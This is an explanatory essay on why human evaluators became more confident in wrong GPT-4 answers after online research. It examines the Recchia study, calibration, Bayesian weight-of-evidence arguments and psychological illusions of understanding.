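# Do the illusion of explanatory depth and the illusion of knowledge explain why evaluators grow more confident in wrong AI answers after online research?

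## What do evaluators do, and what do the two illusions claim?

In AI research, an evaluator is a person who judges whether an AI system's answer is right. Developers use these judgements to train AI systems, by rewarding the kinds of answers that people approve of, and to decide whether a system is reliable enough to release. The illusion of explanatory depth and the illusion of knowledge are psychologists' names for ways in which people overrate what they know or understand. One experiment, the Recchia study, gives a reason to consider whether these illusions affect evaluators. *Confirmation bias* (2025), by Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, reported that evaluators who researched an AI system's answers online became more confident in those answers, including the wrong ones. AAAI, a major AI conference, published a later version of the paper in March 2026.

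### Judging a system that knows more than the judge

Google has thousands of quality raters who help test and improve its search and AI results, and OpenAI has "AI trainers" for the same purpose, according to a 404 Media report cited in *OpenAI Has Quality Raters, AI Trainers* (Schwartz, 2026). In related work, start-ups pay white-collar professionals to teach their jobs to AI models, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026).

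Much judging is easy. Anyone can tell whether a picture contains a bus, and a programmer can run a piece of code to see whether it works. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) of the UK's AI Security Institute, describes tasks at the other extreme, which have no clear criteria of success and on which human judgement goes systematically wrong. A developer can average out random errors by asking more judges, but this doesn't remove systematic errors, because they all lean the same way.

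A factual question outside the evaluator's own training falls in between. A specialist could give the right answer, but the evaluator does not know it. For example, someone without legal training who has to judge an AI system's answer to a question about contract law has no answer of her own to compare it with. She can check whether the reasoning is coherent, search the web for relevant pages, and consider how often the system tends to be right. These checks give her some evidence but can also mislead her, since wrong answers can be fluent too. Recchia and colleagues describe the general predicament as a potential dependency trap. People most want AI systems for questions on which expert human judgement is scarce or unreliable, but they need human judgement to know whether they can rely on the systems there.

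Scalable oversight refers to methods meant to let people judge AI systems that know more than they do. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), Amodei and colleagues used the term in 2016 for a different problem, how to make good use of a limited amount of human oversight. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), by Bowman and colleagues, applied it to AI systems that may be better than their human supervisors at most of what a task requires, which shifted the concern from the judge's limited time to the judge's limited ability. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) extends this to AI systems whose work no single human expert could verify from end to end.

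Researchers have proposed many such methods. In debate, two copies of a model argue for opposite answers before a human judge, in the hope that true arguments persuade better than false ones. Other methods split a hard question into parts small enough for a person to check. According to *Comprehension Audits*, there was no documented case of a leading AI developer using these protocols in production as of October 2026. The simpler arrangement, in which a person reads an answer and looks things up, is therefore worth understanding both for its own sake and as the baseline for more complex methods to beat.

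To study evaluators, researchers need questions whose answers they know and the evaluators don't. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight* built its research programme around sandwiching, an idea Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021. The researchers choose a task on which the AI system outperforms ordinary participants and specialists outperform the system. The participants do their best with the system's help, and the researchers use the specialists' answers only at the end, to mark the result. Those answers stand in for the truth, which would not be readily available if the system were more capable than everyone.

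### Why a confident mistake costs more than a doubtful one

If an evaluator flags doubt about a wrong answer, the developer can send it to a specialist, ask for a second opinion or keep it out of the training data. When the evaluator is confident in a wrong verdict, nobody has a reason to check it again.

Confidence in wrong answers can do direct harm in training. Recchia and colleagues describe a protocol called open consultancy, in which a model picks one side of a two-sided question and justifies its choice. An evaluator then states how likely that side is to be right, and in the original form of the protocol, that probability is the model's reward. A wrong answer would receive twice the reward from an evaluator who puts it at 90% as from one who puts it at 45%, and training makes rewarded behavior more common. Bowkis and colleagues point out that training on human approval also removes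 the mistakes reviewers notice, so the remaining errors are concentrated among those reviewers are least likely to catch.

The same paper considers a plan in which AI agents do much of the research on whether the next, more capable AI system is safe. If the humans and agents find no way to make that system safe, they know they have failed. If their research contains undetected errors, they have failed just as badly but believe they have succeeded, so they may release the system. In a field like physics, later experiments tend to expose such mistakes, but Bowkis and colleagues argue that in AI safety, people may release the system before the mistake is corrected. Their argument is about large bodies of research, so it applies only by analogy to someone checking a single factual answer. The analogy seems fair, because in both cases people who are falsely confident see no reason to check further.

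An evaluator can also doubt too much. If she never commits to a judgment, she marks down good answers along with bad ones, and the developer learns little from her. The developer needs evaluators whose confidence in an answer is higher when the answer is right, and needs a way to measure how closely each evaluator meets that standard.

### Confidence, log odds and calibration

In research on evaluators, confidence means the probability a person assigns to an answer being right. On a question with two possible answers, someone who says 50% is guessing, and someone who says 100% is certain.

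Percentages are awkward for measuring changes in confidence. A move from 50% to 55% is slight. A move from 94% to 99% is the same five points, but it cuts the admitted chance of error from six in a hundred to one in a hundred. For this reason researchers often convert probabilities to log odds. The odds are the probability that the answer is right, *p*, divided by the probability that it is wrong, and the log odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio:

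log odds = ln( *p* / (1 − *p*) )

At 50% the odds are 1 to 1 and the log odds are 0. At 75% the odds are 3 to 1 and the log odds are about 1.1, and at 90% they are 9 to 1 and about 2.2. Below 50% the log odds are negative, about −1.1 at 25%. At 0% and 100% they are infinite, so researchers have to cut the scale off somewhere. In one of their analyses, Recchia and colleagues counted anything below 1% as 1% and anything above 99% as 99%.

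The log-odds scale is useful because independent pieces of evidence add up on it. Under Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability, each piece of evidence multiplies the odds by how many times likelier one was to find it if the answer is right than if it is wrong. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. Suppose an evaluator starts at 50% and finds a web page that she was three times as likely to find if the AI system's answer is right. The page adds 1.1 to her log odds and takes her to 75%. A second page of the same strength takes her to 90%, and a third to about 96%. The gains shrink in percentage points (25, then 15, then about 6), although each page is equally good evidence.

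That sum works only if the pages are independent. If the second page copied its claim from the first, it adds almost no evidence, and an evaluator who counts it in full will be 90% confident when the evidence supports only 75%. Bowkis and colleagues worry about the same mistake on a larger scale. Ten research papers that each suggest an AI system is safe make a strong case together, unless all ten rest on the same false assumption.

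Calibration is how closely an evaluator's stated confidence matches the share of answers that are right. When a well-calibrated evaluator is 80% confident in each of 100 answers, about 80 of them are right. If only 60 are right, she is overconfident at that level. A single wrong answer can't show whether she is overconfident, because it may be one of the 20 she allowed for.

Good calibration is also different from skill at catching errors. An evaluator who knows that an AI system is right three times in four could write 75% beside every answer without reading any of them. She would be perfectly calibrated but would give the developer no new information.

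### What the illusions claim

Much of the psychology deals with self-rated understanding, which is a person's own rating, often on a scale from 1 to 7, of how well she understands something or could explain it. This differs from the probability she assigns to a claim being true, and either can be high while the other is low. A patient may be 95% sure that a drug works and have no idea how, while a historian may understand every detail of the nineteenth-century theory of the ether, the medium that supposedly carried light, and be certain that it is false.

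The illusion of explanatory depth is people's tendency to think they understand how things work in more detail than they do. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil named it in 2002, as Waytz (2017) recounts in *The Illusion of Explanatory Depth*. *Broad effects of shallow understanding* uses a zipper to illustrate the usual demonstration, in which people rate their understanding, try to explain how the thing works, and then lower their rating.

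*Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* (Shiffrin, Stigler and Keil, 2026) lists nine overlapping illusions, the first of which is the illusion of explanatory depth. Another is the belief, when receiving an explanation, that the explainer understands the matter well and that the explanation is correct and complete. An evaluator reading a polished AI answer is in that position. But this illusion is a mistake about whether the explanation is true, whereas the illusion of explanatory depth is a mistake about how much the reader herself understands, so evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for the other.

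"Illusion of knowledge" is a looser term. Writers use it and similar phrases for at least three effects, and the names overlap. Steven Sloman, a Brown University professor who wrote a book on the subject with Philip Fernbach, told Cook in *You Do Not Think Alone* that "the knowledge illusion" was their term for the illusion of explanatory depth.

One of the three effects is that searching the internet makes people overestimate their own knowledge. Matthew Fisher, a psychologist who studied the effect with Mariel Goddu and Keil, says people fail to distinguish information they can look up from knowledge they have mastered. He attributes the effect to the act of searching itself, regardless of what people learn from it. An evaluator under this illusion would overestimate how well she could do without searching.

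Extra information can also raise confidence more than accuracy, with or without the internet. Tsai, Klayman and Hastie, in *Effects of amount of information on judgment accuracy and confidence*, suggest that people do not allow for the limits on their ability to use additional information. A sixth fact may be hard to combine with the first five, yet it can feel just as useful. In *The illusion of knowledge*, Hall, Ariss and Todorov make the stronger claim that more knowledge can make predictions less accurate while making people more confident in them. An evaluator subject to this effect would gain more confidence than accuracy from reading several more pages about contract law.

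The remaining effect is social. People mistake what others know for their own understanding, which Sloman and Rabb call the community-of-knowledge hypothesis in *Your Understanding Is My Understanding*. If it holds, learning that scientists understand a phenomenon could be enough to make people feel that they understand it better, even before they hear any of the explanation. Sloman told Cook that people don't keep track of whether knowledge is in their own heads because it usually makes no difference as long as they can access it.

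These effects may have a common cause. *Too humble for words* proposes that confusing what the community knows with what we know on our own probably also produces the illusion of explanatory depth. We think we understand the zipper because we are dimly aware that somebody does. Sloman calls Google perhaps the most significant member of our community of knowledge, which would give the effect of searching the same cause. Even if they share a cause, the effects distort different things. Explanatory depth, internet search and the community of knowledge all concern people's view of their own understanding, while only the effect of extra information, as Tsai and colleagues and Hall and colleagues state it, concerns confidence in a particular judgement.

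When an evaluator researches an AI system's answer and her confidence in it rises from 75% to 90%, she now thinks someone else's claim is more likely to be true. She may or may not feel that she understands the subject better. Which illusion, if either, describes her increase in confidence?

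## What did the study of evaluators find?

Recchia and colleagues asked each evaluator to rate her confidence three times: before seeing the AI system's answer, after reading it, and after about 20 minutes of web research. On average, confidence was higher after the research than after reading the answer alone, whether the answer was right or wrong. The strength of this evidence depends on what the evaluators had to judge, what they could find, and which comparisons the researchers made.

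### The evaluators and their questions

The researchers recruited 106 freelancers in the UK through Upwork, an online marketplace. All had already completed a smaller version of the task promptly and with some commitment. Each worked through 48 questions over several weeks and earned $17.50 per question, or $840 in all.

The questions came in equal numbers from contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation into Lojban, an artificial language with a grammar based on formal logic. Few of the evaluators knew these subjects. Of 116 people (the 106, plus ten who never saw an AI answer), 16 had worked or trained in medicine, 10 in law, and three had learned a constructed language. They were well educated, though, and 48 had a postgraduate degree.

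Every question had two possible answers. The researchers took the law questions from a guide to the American bar exam and the surgery questions from a textbook, then reworded them and added irrelevant details so that a search would not turn up the originals. Specialists checked that each question still had one clearly correct answer. One Lojban expert wrote the translation questions and another validated them.

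The AI's answers came from gpt-4-0613, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4 from June 2023. For each question, the model wrote out its reasoning step by step and then chose an option. The researchers picked the questions so that the model was right on nine out of twelve in each subject, for a total of 36 right answers and 12 wrong ones. They told the evaluators that the AI was correct "most of the time, but not all of the time", without giving the exact rate.

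For each question, evaluators first used a slider to divide 100% between the two options. They then revealed the AI's answer, read it and set the slider again. Finally, they searched the web while recording their screens and set the slider a third time. They could research the question directly or check particular claims in the AI's answer, but could not use ChatGPT or any other generative AI.

The main purpose of the experiment was to test whether giving evaluators research questions improved their judgements. A random half of the evaluators also received six of these questions, which gpt-4-0613 had written to help people check its own answer. All of the preregistered hypotheses, which were published before the data was collected, were about the questions' effect on people's judgements. The researchers' analysis of confidence in the AI's answers was exploratory.

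### An example in Lojban

One question asked for the better translation of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry." The two options differed only in one word, *klaku* in the first and *krixa* in the second. The AI went through the sentence phrase by phrase, explained that *klaku* means "cry" and *krixa* means "scream", and chose *klaku*.

Someone who knows no Lojban has little reason to prefer either option at first, but the AI's tidy explanation gives her one. In one screen recording, a participant searches Google for both words and opens a Lojban dictionary, which defines *krixa* as crying out, yelling or howling. This definition fits the AI's explanation and supports its choice, though Recchia and colleagues don't state which option is correct.

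Some checks would have been less useful. Two of the AI's six research questions were whether the opening words mean "At the funeral, I" and whether the closing words mean "can only". Both options contain those words, so an evaluator who looked them up would learn that the AI knows some Lojban, but nothing directly about whether *klaku* or *krixa* belongs in the sentence. If she became more confident in *klaku* as a result, it would be because she trusted the AI more.

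The researchers had specialists review the research questions for the 12 wrong answers. On average, the specialists thought 39% of the questions were likely to steer a non-expert in a helpful direction. Even among questions the AI had marked as high priority, the figure was only 55%. The specialists rated the Lojban questions lowest, judging 4 of 18 helpful.

### Accuracy stayed close to the AI's own

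The research questions did not help. Final accuracy averaged 74% for evaluators who didn't receive them and 73% for those who did, a difference that could be due to chance. The AI was right 75% of the time, so an evaluator could have done slightly better than average by skipping the research and agreeing with every answer. The evaluators caught some of the AI's mistakes, but on average they rejected slightly more right answers than wrong ones.

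The experiment ran in two waves. In the first, with 67 people, those who had the research questions were slightly less accurate than those who didn't (72% against 74%). In the second, with 39 people, the researchers added a $15 bonus for each correct answer and told people they could stop early once further research seemed pointless. The gap between the groups disappeared, but accuracy was still only 74% to 75%. Because the pay and the instructions changed together, the experiment can't isolate the effect of the bonus. Still, the researchers' graph for the second wave again shows confidence in wrong answers rising after research, so a substantial bonus did not prevent it.

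Recchia and colleagues also had ten people answer the same 48 questions by searching the web, without seeing any AI answers. They averaged 73%, about the same as the evaluators who had seen the AI's answers. Since those evaluators started out barely better than chance, this suggests that searching could turn up real evidence about the answers. But scores among the ten varied widely. Two people scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 evaluators, while two others scored 50% and 58%, lower than almost all of them.

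The spread among the ten (a standard deviation of 12 percentage points) was two to three times as large as in the main groups. This may be because the AI's answers pulled both weak and strong researchers in the main groups towards its own 75%. That is only a plausible guess, since there were just ten people and they were not assigned at random.

### How much did confidence in wrong answers rise?

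The paper shows confidence in the AI's wrong answers only as points on a graph, but its other numbers allow a rough estimate. With two options, any move towards a wrong AI answer is an equal move, in log odds, away from the correct one. The AI was right on three quarters of the questions, so the average move towards the correct answer is

average move = 0.75 × *R* − 0.25 × *W*

where *R* is the average move towards the AI's answer when it was right and *W* is the average move when it was wrong. For evaluators who had no research questions, the average move from the first rating to the third was 1.17. Recchia and colleagues also found that *R* was larger than *W* by 0.72. Putting these together gives a *W* of about 1.26 and an *R* of about 1.98. An evaluator who began at 50% and moved by these amounts would end up about 78% confident in a wrong answer and 88% confident in a right one.

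The same calculation for the evaluators who had research questions gives a *W* of about 1.25. This agrees with the paper's report that the two groups moved equally far towards wrong answers. The estimates are approximate because the 0.72 comes from a statistical model that adjusts for the evaluators' experience, while the 1.17 is a plain average.

Some of this rise came from reading the AI's answer, before any research. Across all 48 questions, evaluators without research questions gained about 0.77 in log odds towards the correct answer between the second and third ratings, roughly two thirds of their total gain. For the wrong answers alone, the less persuasive the answers were on first reading, the more of the rise must have come from research. If they were as persuasive as the right answers, an evaluator who started at 50% would have reached about 69% after reading a wrong answer and about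 78% after her research.

The researchers did not report a separate statistical test of the rise from the second to the third rating on wrong answers. They plotted the average ratings with 95% confidence intervals, which show the uncertainty in each average, but the claim is about the change between two ratings that the same people gave to the same answers. They did find that evaluators moved significantly less towards wrong answers than towards right ones (p < 0.001). So the evaluators had some ability to tell the two apart, even though they became more confident in both.

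### What the evaluators wrote

Recchia and colleagues asked evaluators to summarise their reasoning in their own words. A common theme was that people became more confident in the AI's answer when they found nothing that specifically contradicted it. The researchers quote four comments from cases where the AI was wrong but confidence rose after research.

One evaluator, working on a question about hearsay, decided that the evidence was admissible under several exceptions and added, "I saw no reasoning that pointed to Option B being the correct answer." Another followed all the research questions, found nothing that disputed the AI's answer, and felt she could have put her confidence at 100%. Both evaluators treated a lack of contrary evidence as support. The strength of that support depends on whether their searches would have found contrary evidence if it existed. On these questions they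 often would not have, because the subjects were difficult and most of the suggested lines of research were poor.

A third evaluator admitted that her research on a legal question had not brought her close to an answer. She leaned towards the AI's option because "more often than not, AI is correct". She was deferring to the AI, and could have reasoned the same way without searching. The fourth researched each of the AI's suggested questions to see whether the results matched its answer, reasoning that a mismatch might expose an error. All the results matched, but the AI's answer was wrong.

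These comments help explain how confidence could rise, but we can't tell from them how often each kind of reasoning occurred, because the researchers chose them as particularly clear examples and did not publish a count. At least three of the four come from people who had the AI's research questions, so they are weaker evidence about the other half of the evaluators. People may also describe their reasoning afterwards as neater than it was.

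Recchia and colleagues attribute the rise in confidence to confirmation bias, which exposure to the AI's answers "appeared to induce." On their account, evaluators saw the AI's answer, came to believe it was probably right, and then grew more confident whenever they found support for any part of it. They also say that the bias may not carry over to stronger oversight methods or to expert judges.

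### Limits of the experiment

The small number of wrong answers (12) limits the study more than the number of evaluators (106). The evaluators gave more than a thousand sets of ratings, but all of these concern the same 12 mistakes, three in each subject. In the researchers' main model, confidence in the correct answer also varied much more between questions than between evaluators, with standard deviations of 0.85 and 0.29 log odds. A few wrong answers that happened to look good after a web search could therefore account for much of the average rise, and a different 12 might give a noticeably different result.

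The experiment had no control group that waited 20 minutes without searching before giving a third rating. People might become more confident from thinking about an answer for longer, or because they feel their view should be firmer by the third rating. A control group would show how much of the rise in confidence came from the research.

It is also unclear how much the evaluators' confidence depended on seeing the AI's answer first. Ten people searched without seeing it, but the paper reports only their accuracy. Their final confidence on the 12 questions would show how confident people become after research when they don't know what the AI said, although a group of ten would give only an imprecise estimate.

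The instructions may also have contributed. In the first wave, the researchers told evaluators who finished early to spend the rest of their 20 minutes verifying claims in the AI's answer. Evaluators who do this will often find that individual claims are true, since even a wrong answer usually contains many correct statements. Their attention to the AI's claims isn't evidence of bias, because they were following instructions. The researchers dropped this instruction in the second wave and the graph still shows a rise, so the instruction can't be the whole explanation.

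The most important gap for the question of the two illusions is that the researchers never asked evaluators how well they understood the hearsay rule or Lojban grammar, either before or after the online research. The data therefore can't show whether evaluators' sense of understanding rose along with their confidence.

Finally, the experiment used an old AI system. Models have improved a lot since June 2023, and many now search the web and cite their sources. Their remaining mistakes may be harder for a layperson to find, but we can't tell from the experiment whether online research would still make people more confident in those mistakes.

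### Has anyone repeated the result?

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have repeated the experiment with its three ratings. The researchers' earlier experiment, in which some people read AI arguments for both options, can't serve as a check because it didn't include web research.

The closest later study, *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026), gave 199 people six factual questions and a chatbot that was wrong on half of them. Participants could check its answers elsewhere, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited. Consulting another AI system predicted higher accuracy, but ordinary web searching did not. This is consistent with the idea that web searches offer weak protection against wrong AI answers. But participants chose whether to check, so those who searched may have differed from those who didn't. The analysis also covers agreement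 and accuracy rather than changes in confidence.

Yazan and colleagues also cite research on false news that more closely parallels the rise in confidence. In five experiments by Aslett and colleagues (2024), searching online to evaluate false or misleading articles made people 18% to 22% more likely to rate them as true. The experiments involved no AI answers, which suggests that searching can strengthen a false belief even without an AI system to trust.

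In another study, *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people who saw a model's two leading candidate answers adopted its suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% when it was wrong. As in the Recchia study, they could tell right suggestions from wrong ones to some extent but still accepted most of the wrong ones.

*Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) describes ten experiments in which people rated the factual correctness of AI-written sentences with different kinds of AI help. People relied too much on the help when it included the AI's verdict and confidence, but not when it consisted only of search results and extracts of evidence. If the same holds for longer research, evaluators might do better to see the evidence before the AI's answer.

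## Can growing more confident in a wrong answer be reasonable?

Growing more confident in a wrong answer can be reasonable in a single case. Suppose an evaluator checks an AI system's answer about contract law by looking for a rule or court decision that conflicts with it. She is more likely to find a conflict if the answer is wrong, so finding none is some evidence that the answer is right, and her confidence should go up. If the answer is wrong anyway, she reasoned well but was unlucky.

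In a made-up example, she starts out 75% confident that an answer is right. Her searches turn up a contradiction for 40% of wrong answers, and for 10% of right ones because she sometimes misreads a page or lands on an inaccurate one. Finding no contradiction is 1.5 times as likely if the answer is right (90% against 60%), so it raises her confidence to 82% (her odds go from 3:1 to 4.5:1). Finding a contradiction is four times as likely if the answer is wrong, so it lowers her confidence to 43%.

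So when the answer is wrong, her research makes her more confident six times out of ten. The other four times, she loses much more confidence than she gained in the six, so her average confidence in wrong answers falls from 75% to 66%. Her average confidence in right answers rises to 78%. Recchia and colleagues reported an average rise in confidence across wrong answers, which is harder to defend as reasonable than a rise in a single case.

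### Why the average should fall

The fall doesn't depend on the numbers in the example. Write *e* for whatever the evaluator's search turns up. Under Bayes' rule, finding *e* changes her log odds by

ln( P(*e* | right) / P(*e* | wrong) )

where P(*e* | right) is the probability of finding *e* if the answer is right. To get the average change over wrong answers, weight each possible finding by how often it occurs when the answer is wrong, and add up:

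average change = Σ P(*e* | wrong) × ln( P(*e* | right) / P(*e* | wrong) ) = −*D*

*D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the distribution of evidence expected if the answer is wrong and the distribution expected if it is right. It measures how strongly, on average, the evidence found for a wrong answer indicates that the answer is wrong. If searches turn up the same things equally often for right and wrong answers, *D* is zero and the evaluator should learn nothing from them. In the example, *D* is 0.31.

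*D* can't be negative, because the natural logarithm of a number is never more than that number minus one. Replacing each logarithm in the sum with this upper bound gives the sum of P(*e* | right) minus the sum of P(*e* | wrong). The first sum is at most 1 and the second is exactly 1, so the average change is zero or less.

Turing used this result to judge in advance how well a codebreaking method would work, as Good (1979), his main statistical assistant in 1941, recalls in *A. M. Turing's statistical work in World War II*. The physicist J. Willard Gibbs had the inequality before Turing. Good's *A List of Properties of Bayes-Turing Factors* states the version needed here, that the expected change in log odds is negative for a false hypothesis unless the evidence is irrelevant. He proves it in *Weight of Evidence*.

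Another of Turing's results limits how often evidence can strongly mislead a careful reasoner. The factor by which evidence multiplies the odds of a false hypothesis averages exactly 1, so evidence can multiply the odds by ten or more for at most one wrong answer in ten.

Hart and Rinott (2020) show in *Posterior Probabilities* that the average also falls when confidence is measured in ordinary percentages. They imagine Alice, who doesn't know the truth, and Carroll, who does. Alice expects new evidence to leave her confidence unchanged on average, while Carroll expects it to move Alice's confidence towards the truth. The researchers who studied the evaluators were in Carroll's position, because they knew which 12 answers were wrong.

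The proof doesn't depend on the evaluator's starting confidence. Someone who trusts AI far too much and starts out 95% confident should still, on average, lose confidence in wrong answers when she researches them. Too much trust in AI therefore can't by itself explain why research raised evaluators' confidence, though it can explain why their confidence was high.

The proof assumes that she knows how often her searches expose errors, that she has already taken full account of the AI's answer, and that the wrong answers are typical. If average confidence in wrong answers really rose, at least one of these assumptions must be false.

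### Overrating one's power to find errors

Suppose searches expose 15% of wrong answers and raise a false alarm on 10% of right ones. An evaluator who knows this should barely change her confidence when she finds no problem, but one who greatly overestimates her searches' ability to catch errors will treat the same result as strong evidence that the answer is right. The table shows how confidence changes for three evaluators who all start at 75% and apply Bayes' rule correctly.

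| Share of errors she thinks a search exposes | Confidence if she finds no contradiction | Confidence if she finds one | Average confidence in wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% (correct) | 76% | 67% | just under 75% |
| 40% | 82% | 43% | 76% |
| 80% | 93% | 27% | 83% |

The last evaluator misjudges her own ability to find errors. She becomes eight points more confident in wrong answers, on average, even though she doesn't favour the AI's side or ignore anything she found.

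In principle, the evaluator could notice that her searches are weaker than she thinks without knowing any of the right answers. Over 48 questions, of which the AI gets 36 right, she should expect to find about 13 contradictions, but she will find only about five. However, she would also find about five if her searches were as good as she thinks and the AI were right 98% of the time. If she concludes that the AI is that accurate, her weak searches will make her trust it even more.

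Recchia and colleagues say that evaluators in their study often failed to find important information that contradicted the AI, so their searches were probably weak. The instructions also warned evaluators that the questions "may be very hard to answer, even when searching the internet." An evaluator who took this warning seriously would not have given much weight to finding nothing, but some evaluators' comments show that they did.

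In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) found that people revise their beliefs too much in response to weak evidence and too little in response to strong evidence. They found this in an experiment and in data from betting and financial markets. An empty search on a hard legal question is weak evidence, so we would expect evaluators to overreact to it.

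This explanation is still an inference, because nobody asked the evaluators how often they thought 20 minutes of searching would expose a wrong answer. Asking them would have tested the explanation fairly directly.

### Catching up after a cautious second rating

Evaluators may have raised their confidence too little when they first read the AI's answer. They knew that the AI was right most of the time, which is a good reason to start well above 50%. But someone who is about to spend 20 minutes checking an answer may see no point in committing herself yet. If she leaves the slider at 65% and moves it to 75% at the end, her confidence has risen after research even if the research didn't cause the rise.

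The timing would also fit Augenblick and colleagues' pattern, in which people tend to react too little to strong evidence. An answer from a system that is right three times in four is fairly strong evidence.

This could explain about two thirds of the rise in confidence, measured in log odds. On the rough estimate given earlier, which assumes that wrong answers were as persuasive as right ones on first reading, confidence in wrong answers rose from about 69% to about 78%. The AI's actual success rate was 75%, so this could explain the move from 69% to 75%.

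The evaluators' online research should have pushed their confidence in wrong answers below 75%. Their confidence rose 0.72 more in log odds for right answers than for wrong ones. Turing found that when evidence consists of many small independent pieces, it raises the log odds of true hypotheses, on average, about as much as it lowers those of false ones. Splitting the 0.72 evenly around 75% therefore gives a benchmark of about 81% for right answers and 68% for wrong ones. The evaluators' estimated averages were higher, at 88% and 78%.

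But the evaluators didn't know the exact rate. If they assumed it was about 83%, the same calculation gives 88% and 78%, matching the estimates. So the published averages are compatible with people who guessed slightly too high a rate for the AI, were slow to act on that guess, and otherwise handled the evidence well.

That is unlikely to be the full explanation, because the evaluators linked their growing confidence, in their comments, to what they found or failed to find. But the published data can't rule it out.

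Recchia and colleagues may already have the data to test this, though their paper reports no such analysis. They told evaluators to move the slider during their research whenever they learned something that made them substantially more or less sure, and the screen recordings captured these movements. If confidence rose when evaluators opened a relevant page, the research probably caused the increase. If it rose only at the end, with no discovery beforehand, delay becomes a more plausible explanation.

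### Wrong answers that the web seems to support

The proof covers wrong answers in general, but its result can fail for a particular group of them. Hart and Rinott warn that their inequality may reverse for someone who knows not only that an answer is wrong but also, for example, what kind of error it contains.

Suppose the evaluator whose searches expose 40% of errors faces two equally common kinds, and her searches expose 70% of shallow errors but only 10% of deep ones. She knows the overall rate but can't tell which kind she is facing. Her average confidence then falls to 55% on shallow errors and rises to 78% on deep ones, although she has made no mistake. If the 12 wrong answers in the study were mostly deep errors, the evaluators' rise in confidence could be reasonable.

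Only extreme bad luck in the choice of questions could raise average confidence on its own. In the example, at least 11 of the 12 errors would have to be deep for average confidence to rise at all, and the chance of that is about 0.3%. The odds would change with other numbers, but a large rise always needs a very lopsided set of questions.

It is more plausible that AI errors in general are hard to expose by searching. To decide whether gpt-4-0613 got a question wrong, the researchers ran it five times and took the majority answer, which tends to exclude one-off slips and keep persistent errors. A language model learns largely from text like that found on the web, so it may get a question persistently wrong because that text is sparse or misleading. An evaluator who searches the web would then run into the same problem. Her mistake would be easier to understand, but she would still be overrating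 her search.

We can't tell from the published data how misleading the web was on these 12 questions. For each one, specialists judged that at least one of the AI's six research questions would help a non-expert, so useful lines of research existed, but for four of the 12 they judged only one helpful. If the ten people who searched without seeing the AI's answers mostly chose the wrong option on these questions, the web itself was probably misleading, but the paper gives only their overall accuracy.

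### Average confidence over all the questions

A well-calibrated evaluator's average confidence across right and wrong answers should stay level as she researches. If she expected it to rise, she would already have reason to be more confident. In the first example, her confidence ends at 78% on three quarters of the answers and 66% on the rest, which averages to 75%, where she began. For the evaluator who thinks her searches expose 80% of errors when they expose 15%, average confidence rises to 86%.

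The 12 wrong answers make up only a quarter of the questions, so this check depends much less on whether they were unusual. Even if all 12 had been deep errors, the careful evaluator's overall average would have risen by only three points.

The evaluators seem to fail the check. Their final confidence, an estimated 88% on right answers and 78% on wrong ones, averages about 85%, up from 69% before the research. With 88% confidence in right answers, they would have averaged 75% overall only if their confidence in wrong ones had been about 36%.

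However, these percentages come from averages of log odds, which give a lot of weight to extreme ratings. Someone who says 99% on half the questions and 50% on the other half has an average confidence of just under 75%, but her average log odds correspond to 91%. The evaluators' average confidence could therefore be well below 85%. The paper doesn't report it, but Recchia and colleagues have put their data online, so anyone could calculate it from the slider positions. Catching up would be a good explanation if the average rose only to about 75%. If it rose well above that, the evaluators either overestimated how often the AI was right or gave their research too much weight.

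## What does the illusion of explanatory depth show?

An evaluator might give her web research too much weight because she thinks she understands the subject better than she does. The best-known evidence that people overestimate their understanding comes from studies of the illusion of explanatory depth, in which people rate their understanding of something lower after trying to explain it. Psychologists still disagree about what this drop means.

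### Rating, explaining and rating again

Rozenblit and Keil reported the original experiments in *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science* (2002). They first taught participants to rate their own understanding from 1 to 7. Wilson writes in *Strength and Persistence of the Illusion of Explanatory Depth* that participants saw examples of what someone at 1, 4 or 7 could say about how a crossbow works. According to *Understanding, fast and shallow*, participants then rated their understanding of 48 items, such as zippers and can openers.

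Next, participants wrote a step-by-step explanation of four of the items, showing how each step causes the next, and rated themselves again. Then they answered a diagnostic question about each item that required knowing the mechanism. Silk-Eglit and Kurtz (2011), in *Types of Cognitive Content and the Role of Relational Processing*, reused this procedure with a hand-operated air pump and asked how pulling the handle makes air enter the chamber. After another rating, participants read a short expert explanation and rated again how much they had known at the start. Finally, they rated how well they now understood the item.

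Each step makes it harder to keep a mistaken rating. Someone who has written a vague explanation can still believe that she knows the details and left them out. To answer the diagnostic question, she has to supply one of those details. If she gets it wrong without noticing, she can then compare her answer with the expert text. The separate rating at the end lets her record what she has just learned without counting it as something she knew before.

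Ylikoski's *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding in Science* (2009) reports that participants' ratings of their own understanding dropped strongly at each re-rating across several studies, and that participants were often shocked by their own ignorance. Rozenblit and Keil warned some participants about the test in advance, in case people had rated themselves carelessly because they didn't expect one. The warning made the drop smaller but didn't remove it, according to a passage quoted in Skeptophilia's *the illusion of understanding* (2015).

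Körner, Schütz and Petersen (2024), in *It doesn't matter if you are in charge of the trees*, also found the drop for devices, in three preregistered studies with 607 people in total. The drop can be modest. In the first experiment of *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, with 240 people recruited online, people's average rating of how well they understood a device fell from 3.99 to 3.60 after they tried to explain it.

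### Why explanations differ from facts, procedures and stories

Rozenblit and Keil also tested other kinds of knowledge, including national capitals, film plots and procedures such as cooking pasta. According to Silk-Eglit and Kurtz's summary, people's ratings did not fall for procedures and fell much less for facts and stories. If people overrated everything they knew, their ratings should have fallen by about as much in these tests. Rozenblit and Keil concluded that they had found something more specific than general overconfidence.

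The causes they proposed help explain the difference. People can easily test whether they know a capital, because the name either comes to mind or it doesn't. It is harder to tell when an explanation is complete. "The slider pushes the teeth of the zipper together" sounds complete until someone asks what keeps the teeth together after the slider has passed. People also rarely explain things, so they have few past failures to learn from.

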